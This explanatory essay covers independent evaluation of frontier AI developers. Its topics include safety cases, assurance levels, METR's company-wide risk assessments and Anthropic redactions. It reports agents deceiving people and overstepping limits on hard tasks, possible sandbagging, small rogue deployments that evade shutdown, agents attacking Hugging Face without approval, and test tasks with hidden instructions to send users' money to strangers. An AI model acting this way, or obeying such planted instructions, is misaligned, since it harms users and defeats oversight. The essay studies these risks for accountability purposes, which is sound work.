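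Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to argue that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Hong and colleagues published their study about six months after its last session. METR (2026) also concludes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

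A developer that can't argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm has to show that its safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes doing this with an "uplift model". The developer estimates the risk without its AI, then the risk with an unprotected version, and then how much the safeguards reduce it. That last estimate depends on how long the safeguards take to defeat and how many people would make the effort. As another invented example, suppose 10 in 10,000 novices would succeed with existing tools and 40 in 10,000 with the unprotected model. If the safeguards stop nine-tenths of the additional 30, the remaining uplift is 3 in 10,000.

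The calculation doesn't show whether 3 in 10,000 is acceptable. A worked safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses a target of 1 in 10,000, but lists among its open defeaters that nobody has derived that number. Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical threshold because they think it would suggest more precision than current evaluations can provide. Their choice is honest, but it leaves the reviewer to decide what "unacceptable" means.

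### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim is that the model can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind argues that a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The company tested Gemini for both abilities and argued that it did not have enough of them.

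*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on about four person-months spent looking for weaknesses in this argument. The reviewers found that the published case did not define severe harm or specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They could not establish whether anyone had used the case to decide on Gemini's release or whether it was only a research exercise.

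The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither failure involved concealment. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion the reviewers used to define severe harm. Both cases show that ordinary oversight can miss a single disastrous change, but because they were accidents, they don't show how easily a model could cause such a failure on purpose.

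The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. The case also offered no proof that Gemini hadn't been sandbagging, which is an especially serious omission because a model with these abilities would be unusually good at failing the tests on purpose.

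Barrett and colleagues had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some of the missing material may exist inside the company. They also praise the case as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and this explicitness allowed them to find specific faults. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the field more broadly, arguing that alignment researchers' borrowing from safety engineering has had significant limitations.

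### The four AI Assurance Levels

Most people who rely on an audit will never see the evidence behind it, so they need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this. A level describes how much confidence the audit can support, whatever its verdict, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

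| Level | Scope and duration | Access | Confidence it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system; a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents | No glaring problems, provided the company's statements are true | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
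| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices; at least several months | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; unredacted safety cases; staff interviews | In the areas examined, practice matches policy and the company didn't cherry-pick its results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | The whole company; several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | The conclusion is highly likely to be true, and most concealment would come to light | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
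| AAL-4, very high | The whole company; continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of weights and hardware; visits at short notice | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

In the worked example, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no sign, in three weeks of testing, that the model could help a novice. Weak elicitation or sandbagging could still explain that result. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's tests, use access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, and confirm that the tested model was the one customers get. At AAL-3, auditors would directly verify every material part of the safety case. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might eventually be necessary to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

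A higher assurance level protects against a dishonest or careless company, but it can't make up for weak science. An AAL-4 auditor could be nearly certain that a developer had described its elicitation truthfully and still not know whether a better harness would double the score.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, which began in October, provides some of what an AAL-2 audit would need.

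AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible because they require tools such as reliable accounting for every large use of computing power, so that a company can't hide a training run. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon. They estimated very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the upper two levels several million dollars a year. Those are small sums for a frontier developer, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

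### What developers should disclose

People outside the audit can check a developer's reasoning only if the developer reports how it ran the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 reporting criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

Under STREAM, a report should explain which threat a test is relevant to, give a sample question, and state what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It should give the number of questions and describe how the developer scored them and how well the graders agreed. It should also specify the exact version of the model, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods. Results should come with the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and either a human score for comparison or a reason for leaving it out. The report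 should connect the results to an overall conclusion, say what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and mention any notable disagreements about it, as well as how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

Some of the evidence could help someone build a weapon. The developer can leave that evidence out of the public report and show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, whose statement then appears in the report.

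McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a developer could get full marks for describing a useless test perfectly. The standard also leaves out laboratory trials with human participants, which may be more informative now that models pass most of the quick tests.

Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard and counted 23 applicable criteria out of 28, since some criteria are alternatives, such as separate questions for human and automated grading. At least one report fully met each of 8 criteria, and at least one partly met each of another 8. No report met the other 7. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did together. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

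None of the reports included a sample question. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons, and without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Without full details of elicitation, outsiders couldn't check the claim that failed in the worked example.

All three graders had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. But these reports were unusually detailed for their time, so other companies were probably disclosing less. Governments have begun to give similar advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, recommends that evaluators state what decision or use a test is meant to inform.

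### Who has to prove what

Some critics argue that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because the developer releases the model unless outside testers find a danger. These critics believe that if leading experts warn that a technology could cause human extinction, its developers should have to prove it is safe before they continue. AISI does not certify any system as safe, which lends this argument some weight. If the tests can't establish safety, passing them shouldn't be enough to justify a release.

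A clean test result may make an unproven model look approved. This worry is more plausible than the claim that evaluations shifted the burden of proof, because developers in most places never had a legal duty to prove their models safe.

Supporters of safety cases reply that these put the burden back on the developer, who has to make the argument, and that any gap in it counts against release. Barrett and colleagues took this approach to Google DeepMind's case, setting out to show that the system was not safe. They note that if they had been in close contact with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analysis.

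Company policies have moved partway towards this. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that models with critical capabilities would go into general release only after a corporate governance body had approved a safety case. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company later extended these reviews to large internal rollouts. But the company approves its own safety cases. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, concludes that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

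Anthropic has weakened its policy in one respect. In early February 2026, the policy still required an "affirmative case" about the risks of misaligned models once their ability to do AI research passed a certain threshold. The company rewrote the policy two weeks later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, ideally with third parties judging whether it is adequate, but Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, although it did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but without the commitment to pause, a weak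 safety argument would not necessarily stop a release.

A developer can still release a model without first convincing anyone outside the company that it is safe, so practice so far supports the critics on their main point. Safety cases have nevertheless made developers' reasoning easier to challenge, and uncertainty sometimes counts against the developer. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had passed the biological threshold, it added the stronger safeguards anyway. That step was voluntary and feasible at the time, but Anthropic expects the protections for more capable models to be much harder for one company to provide alone.

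## Assessing a whole company from the inside

An outsider reading a safety case has to take many of its premises on trust. If the argument depends on monitoring, the reader needs to know whether the monitors cover every agent, who can switch them off and how quickly somebody looks at the alerts. Testing the model won't reveal these facts about the company. In 2026 METR, the nonprofit that runs the time-horizon tests, began to assess frontier developers as organisations. At first it worked mostly from models and information that the companies supplied. By October six of its staff had employee-like access to Anthropic's internal systems.

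### Why testing one model at a time is not enough

METR's older reports each cover one or two models, usually around the time of release. That schedule works for assessing misuse by the public, which can't begin until the public has the model. It works much less well for loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against the wishes of the people running them and those people can't stop them. Developers use a new model for their own coding and experiments before they release it, and some models are never released. An agent with access to a laboratory's servers and training software can also do things that a customer's chatbot can't.

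The same model can be much riskier at one company than at another, and an evaluation of the model alone would not detect the difference. Suppose two developers run agents built on the same model. One gives each agent only the passwords it needs and keeps the logs on a machine the agents can't reach, and its staff read alerts within the hour. The other lets agents use engineers' own accounts and reviews the logs once a week.

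METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposes assessing each company "as an entity" at regular intervals and combining the results into a public judgement on the whole industry. After the first round, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called this much more promising for misalignment than assessing a single model when it goes on sale. Each approach covers gaps in the other. For example, a model released between two periodic assessments may get no outside review unless it is assessed separately. METR still does both, and published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

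### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first trial of the new approach, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to get rid of one.

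Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. METR also asked the companies for non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on all four.

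METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. One of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, asks an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which a rogue agent would need to stay hidden.

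METR put little weight on scenario tests when assessing motive. Instead, it collected real incidents from companies' published reports, private disclosures and its own tests, and rated each one on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it had done to conceal this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Relying on incidents avoids much of the problem of evaluation awareness. But METR could only collect incidents that somebody had noticed and chosen to share, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave.

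On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although its quality varied and it was not foolproof. The best models still needed to reason in words on hard tasks, so the people monitoring them could read that reasoning.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Both limits assume that the company reacts, and a small deployment that nobody suspects would not trigger an investigation. Much of the reassurance therefore depends on how the company responds to the first warning.

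METR published its findings on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment window closed, and warned that rogue deployments would become substantially harder to dislodge within months. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and coordinated without approval. This was not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because the agents were running in a test that OpenAI had authorised. METR tentatively plans another round for late 2026.

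No company could veto the public report, but any company could leave at any point before approving the release of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. Each company got a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small edits in response. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

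The rule allowing companies to leave silently is the most worrying of these. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't tell whether any others started. If companies tended to leave after seeing a bad private report, the industry-wide finding would make the industry look better than it is. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main question. A customer choosing between Google and OpenAI would therefore learn little about which one monitors its agents more carefully, even though METR assessed each company separately.

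METR disclosed these compromises itself and partly attributes them to its need for good working relationships. One reader commented under METR's summary: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right for a voluntary scheme. METR stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

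### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic regularly writes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR has reviewed several. Such a review is a smaller job than the Frontier Risk Report. The company supplies an argument, and METR judges whether the evidence supports it.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and development (R&D). The report cited a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do the whole job.

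The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had a narrow scope and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers had agreed to do it before Anthropic offered METR deeper access, under older terms that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither. After feedback from the company, the reviewers made minor changes that did not alter any conclusion.

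Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its July models low. However, they credited the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Non-public examples in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

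If a company is safe mostly because its models can't yet do much harm, how fast those models improve is very important. METR's longest assessment at Anthropic was about this rate of improvement.

### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up development, companies may have less time to test each new model and improve their safeguards.

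The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model.

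*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR had tested internal models directly for the Frontier Risk Report, so this assessment was shallower in that respect. METR could check whether Anthropic's figures were consistent and ask staff what the figures meant, but it did not produce the underlying scores.

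The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, ECI. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards. The acceleration is the later pace divided by the earlier one. METR also recorded when most of the company's employees first got access to each model, so that models the company never sold could go on the same timeline as public ones.

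| METR's analysis | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise | 24 (16 to 36) |

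The 1.4 is outside the 95% interval around the 1.9. This is possible because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty varies, and those choices matter at least as much. Brinsa adds that METR considered most of the alternative analyses about equally consistent with the data. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to the benchmark evidence than the interval is.

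METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's scores before late 2025 may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, so its own past is an easy standard to beat.

Most of the METR team still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, because they had evidence besides the benchmarks. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks with gradable results, a qualification that press coverage sometimes dropped. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

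It was harder to establish how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, a figure it describes as subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus. One researcher described trying far more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

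In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company as a whole might be progressing only twice as fast. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run, and many of the extra experiments may lead nowhere.

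### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

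The public statement was arguably accurate, but it left out most of the doubt. The omission matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold for research acceleration as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that, based on the published assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appears to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

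### The redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

This is a reasonable concern. A detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would be very useful to its competitors, and anyone worried about the pace of AI development should not want them to have it. But the same information is commercially valuable, so the company has both safety and business reasons to redact it, and an outsider can't tell which led to a particular redaction. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder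 to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This improves on the Frontier Risk Report, where METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant. But METR had trouble describing some of the missing evidence without revealing it.

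Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmarks. That may be true of the overall conclusion, since most of the team settled on an estimate of about two despite the wide range of benchmark results. But METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious loss, because whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on whether something else, such as computing power, starts to limit it.

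### The embedded evaluators' terms

On 15 October, two weeks before this assessment ended, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in which six METR employees would work in its offices with company hardware. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access to tools and systems as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

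METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to see this material on the public's behalf and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says the evaluators need expertise in how evaluations can go wrong and shouldn't hold equity in the company.

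The terms of METR's work have changed a good deal within a year.

| Engagement in 2026 | What METR could examine | Could the company block publication? | What could the company remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | The best internal models, their raw reasoning and information from the companies | No, but it could withdraw silently | Non-public facts about itself, often without a note |
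| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report only | Yes, though Anthropic did not | Any part, though Anthropic removed nothing |
| Research acceleration, August to October | Internal data, the private risk report and staff, but not unreleased models | METR controlled its own conclusions | Any non-public information, with METR free to disclose that this had happened |
| Embedded team, from October | Internal tools and systems, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | No | Certain sensitive findings |

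A power to redact can have much of the effect of a veto. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a company's monitoring is poor, citing six incidents. If the company removes five of them as sensitive, the published conclusion looks like an opinion, and the company can dismiss it as thinly supported. The evaluator's best defence is to state publicly that most of the evidence is missing, as METR did in November.

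Other developers have put less in place. OpenAI's pilot, which critics consider too narrow, began a month after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI had already let METR attack its internal monitoring and examine the agents behind the Hugging Face incident. Both exercises were valuable, but each had a set subject and an end date. A team with standing access can investigate an unexpected problem, or return three months later to check whether the company fixed it.

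Google and Meta gave METR their best internal models for the Frontier Risk Report pilot, which covered one month. This is the clearest evidence of deep access at either company. METR says it has also piloted risk assessments with Amazon. xAI has given METR access and free use of its models. None of these arrangements amounts to having evaluators inside the company.

Anthropic's arrangement is also unproven. Most of METR's published work there, including the acceleration assessment, comes from engagements that began before the arrangement. The first real test will be a finding that Anthropic would prefer not to see published. METR's review of the summer's security incidents, which Anthropic said it was planning, could produce one.

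### Whether access produces evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) expresses a doubt about all these arrangements, since an evaluator can see a great deal inside a company and still produce nothing that outsiders can check.

METR's autumn publications on Anthropic fit this worry fairly well. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a single document and published their review without redactions. The acceleration team spent eleven weeks with internal data and staff, but couldn't show most of the evidence that had persuaded it. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect more like them, because a company guards its most valuable information most closely. The deeper an evaluator goes, the more of its findings the company will want to keep secret.

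Access has still given the public information it would not otherwise have. Without the unreleased models, the AECI scores could plausibly reflect a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models appeared, but adding the unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely. Without the private risk report, outsiders would not know that "not yet by a factor of 2" hid an estimate just below two.

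Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditors verifying companies' claims is premature, because companies make few safety claims precise enough to verify and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. Outside investigators should therefore concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would then need to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

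Publication would also let companies learn how their competitors handle monitoring, which they rarely discuss with each other in enough detail to copy. It would help the public tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, too. If evaluators published only a verdict, a company could hire the most lenient one and few people would notice.

Cotra concedes that METR's own work falls short of this standard. METR published an appendix on methods with its Hugging Face investigation, but not its code or the prompts it used to analyse the agents' behaviour. The acceleration assessment came out six weeks after Cotra's essay and falls further short, although this was mostly Anthropic's decision.

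Repeatable methods would let another team check the work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. The AECI analysis is at least partly repeatable. Within days of its publication, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used a coding agent to redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at the Mythos models followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, compared with METR's 1.9, also fitted the points quite well. That would suggest that part of the gain came once and won't recur. dprkay could do this only because Anthropic had allowed METR to publish the scores. Nobody outside can redo the interviews or reassess the training data that METR saw.

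METR has since proposed a standard assessment that it could repeat at any developer. For the alignment part, METR would analyse the company's internal incidents and consider whether training might have hidden signs of something worse. For the control part, it would assess whether agents could get away with serious harm, and for the last part, it would measure how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. Repeating the same assessment can show change over time even if the method is imperfect. For example, if METR's measure of acceleration is always 20% too high, a rise from one assessment to the next is still informative.

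Disclosing redactions is easier, and METR has shown that it can be done. With a list of missing evidence, readers can see which conclusions they can check and which they have to accept on METR's word. The list would be more useful if METR also said whether each missing item had raised or lowered its estimate, which often wouldn't reveal the item itself. For the most sensitive material, somebody outside the company could read the full version. Mowshowitz wants Congress to do this, by subpoena if necessary. A government institute with security clearances could do it with less confrontation, but the public would benefit only if the institute published its view.

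Several evaluators could disagree in public, which members of a single team rarely do. METR's staff were not unanimous about the acceleration, and a second team with the same data might well have settled on 1.4, which would have shown readers how much the result depended on judgement. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. But SecureBio's findings on biological risk would not check METR's view of research acceleration. To get a second opinion, Anthropic would have to let two teams answer the same question.

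Even then, two teams that relied on the same selection of company records could make the same mistake. If Anthropic had left out disappointing training runs, both would overestimate the acceleration, and their agreement would make the error more convincing. Evaluators need to be able to search for records that nobody thought to give them. In the eleven-week assessment, METR had to ask for information and Anthropic could refuse. Access to the company's own tools should let the embedded team find at least some of that information without asking.

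## Checking the assessors

METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace depends on one team's reading of evidence that almost nobody else can see. Similarly, a doctor who orders a blood test can't watch the technician carry it out. Medical quality schemes therefore send identical samples to many laboratories and compare the results. A laboratory whose result is far from the rest has to find out why.

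AI evaluators have begun to try something similar. Where nobody can check a result this way, readers have to judge it by the assessor's qualifications and by whether the assessor had a reason to be lenient.

### What metrology asks of a measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, starts from a quantity defined precisely enough for a second laboratory to repeat the measurement. One example is the share of Cybench tasks that a given model solves with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, at a temperature of 0.7, using a command line and Python. (Cybench is a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and temperature controls how random a model's output is.) "Hacking ability" is too vague, because two competent teams could measure different things under that name. But people rarely want the Cybench figure except as a guide to hacking ability, and someone still has to argue that it is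 a good one.

A measurement also needs a stated uncertainty. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's acceleration covered only the uncertainty in the scores. A metrologist would also try to estimate the uncertainty from choices such as the harness, the grader and which models to include, and combine all of these sources into one margin.

Laboratories calibrate their instruments on reference samples with known values. An AI evaluator could do this with an old open-weight model, because a downloaded copy never changes. If several laboratories had already agreed on the model's score, a new evaluator could test it first, and an unexpected score would point to a fault in the harness or the scoring. Reference tasks are also useful, but they become unreliable once developers can train on them. For conduct tests, the closest thing to a reference sample is a model with a planted flaw, like the one in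 Anthropic's blind audit.

Independent laboratories can check one another by measuring the same thing and comparing results. If they disagree by more than their stated margins of error, at least one of them has made a mistake or understated its uncertainty. Agreement is weaker evidence that the results are correct, because the laboratories may use the same faulty scorer.

### Joint tests by national institutes

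Governments have come closest to such a comparison. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint exercises by an international network of ten government AI institutes. The United States, the UK and Singapore led the first, a pilot, in 2024. The second, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), tested models in languages including Cantonese and Telugu. In the third, in mid-2025, nine participants tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the participants wanted to learn about methods more than about the models.

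Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used 156 tasks, most adapted from public benchmarks, in each of nine languages. Some asked the agent outright to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which a file contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third type, a vague request could lead a careless agent to post a password. The tools were simulated to prevent real-world effects. Human annotators and two judge models then marked each run pass or fail.

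The larger of the two agents passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. One judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Errors this large can seriously distort a pass rate. If the annotators passed an agent on 46% of tasks and a judge disagreed with them on 25% of tasks, always in the agent's favour, the judge's pass rate would be 71%.

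The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than people. In one task, the judges classified a request for the agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another, a judge recorded an "outright refusal" even after recognising that the agent had started on a harmful task.

The human annotators weren't a perfect reference either. They sometimes disagreed about the same run, and some insisted on a pass or a fail where others marked the run as impossible to assess. Much of this disagreement came from the tasks. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that sends personal data to a doctor without anonymising it has leaked the data. Until someone decides, what the test measures is undefined, and better graders won't help. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on pass and fail criteria before running such tasks.

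The UK led the part on cybersecurity. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models, called E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. They ran ten attempts at each task with common settings, and then each institute changed different settings.

| What changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| The benchmark | The largest effect; both models found Cybench much harder |
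| Temperature | Model E did worse at high temperatures; Model F changed little |
| The agent's prompt, or removing one tool | No significant effect |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| More attempts at each task | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |

The temperature result is a small example of why others should check an assessor's work. The report's analysis consistently finds that Model E was the sensitive one, but its recommendations swap the two models.

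Evaluators can learn a good deal from these exercises about how settings and judges affect a score, but less about whether two institutes would get the same one. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks for everybody. In the cybersecurity part, the final statistical model included the token limit, tools, prompts and temperature, but not which institute had run the test.

Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every exercise. Australia ran independent tests in both later exercises, but Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them. Kiswahili was one of the three languages in which the judges were least reliable, and the people best placed to notice the judges' errors had the least control over the judges. Published reports may understate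 what the other partners did, and Canada may have preferred to specialise in annotation. Still, an institute needs to be able to run a test to confirm the lead institute's result.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Even perfect agreement between laboratories would not show that the test is valid, meaning that it measures what people think it measures. The agent exercise revealed several cases in which the test was not valid.

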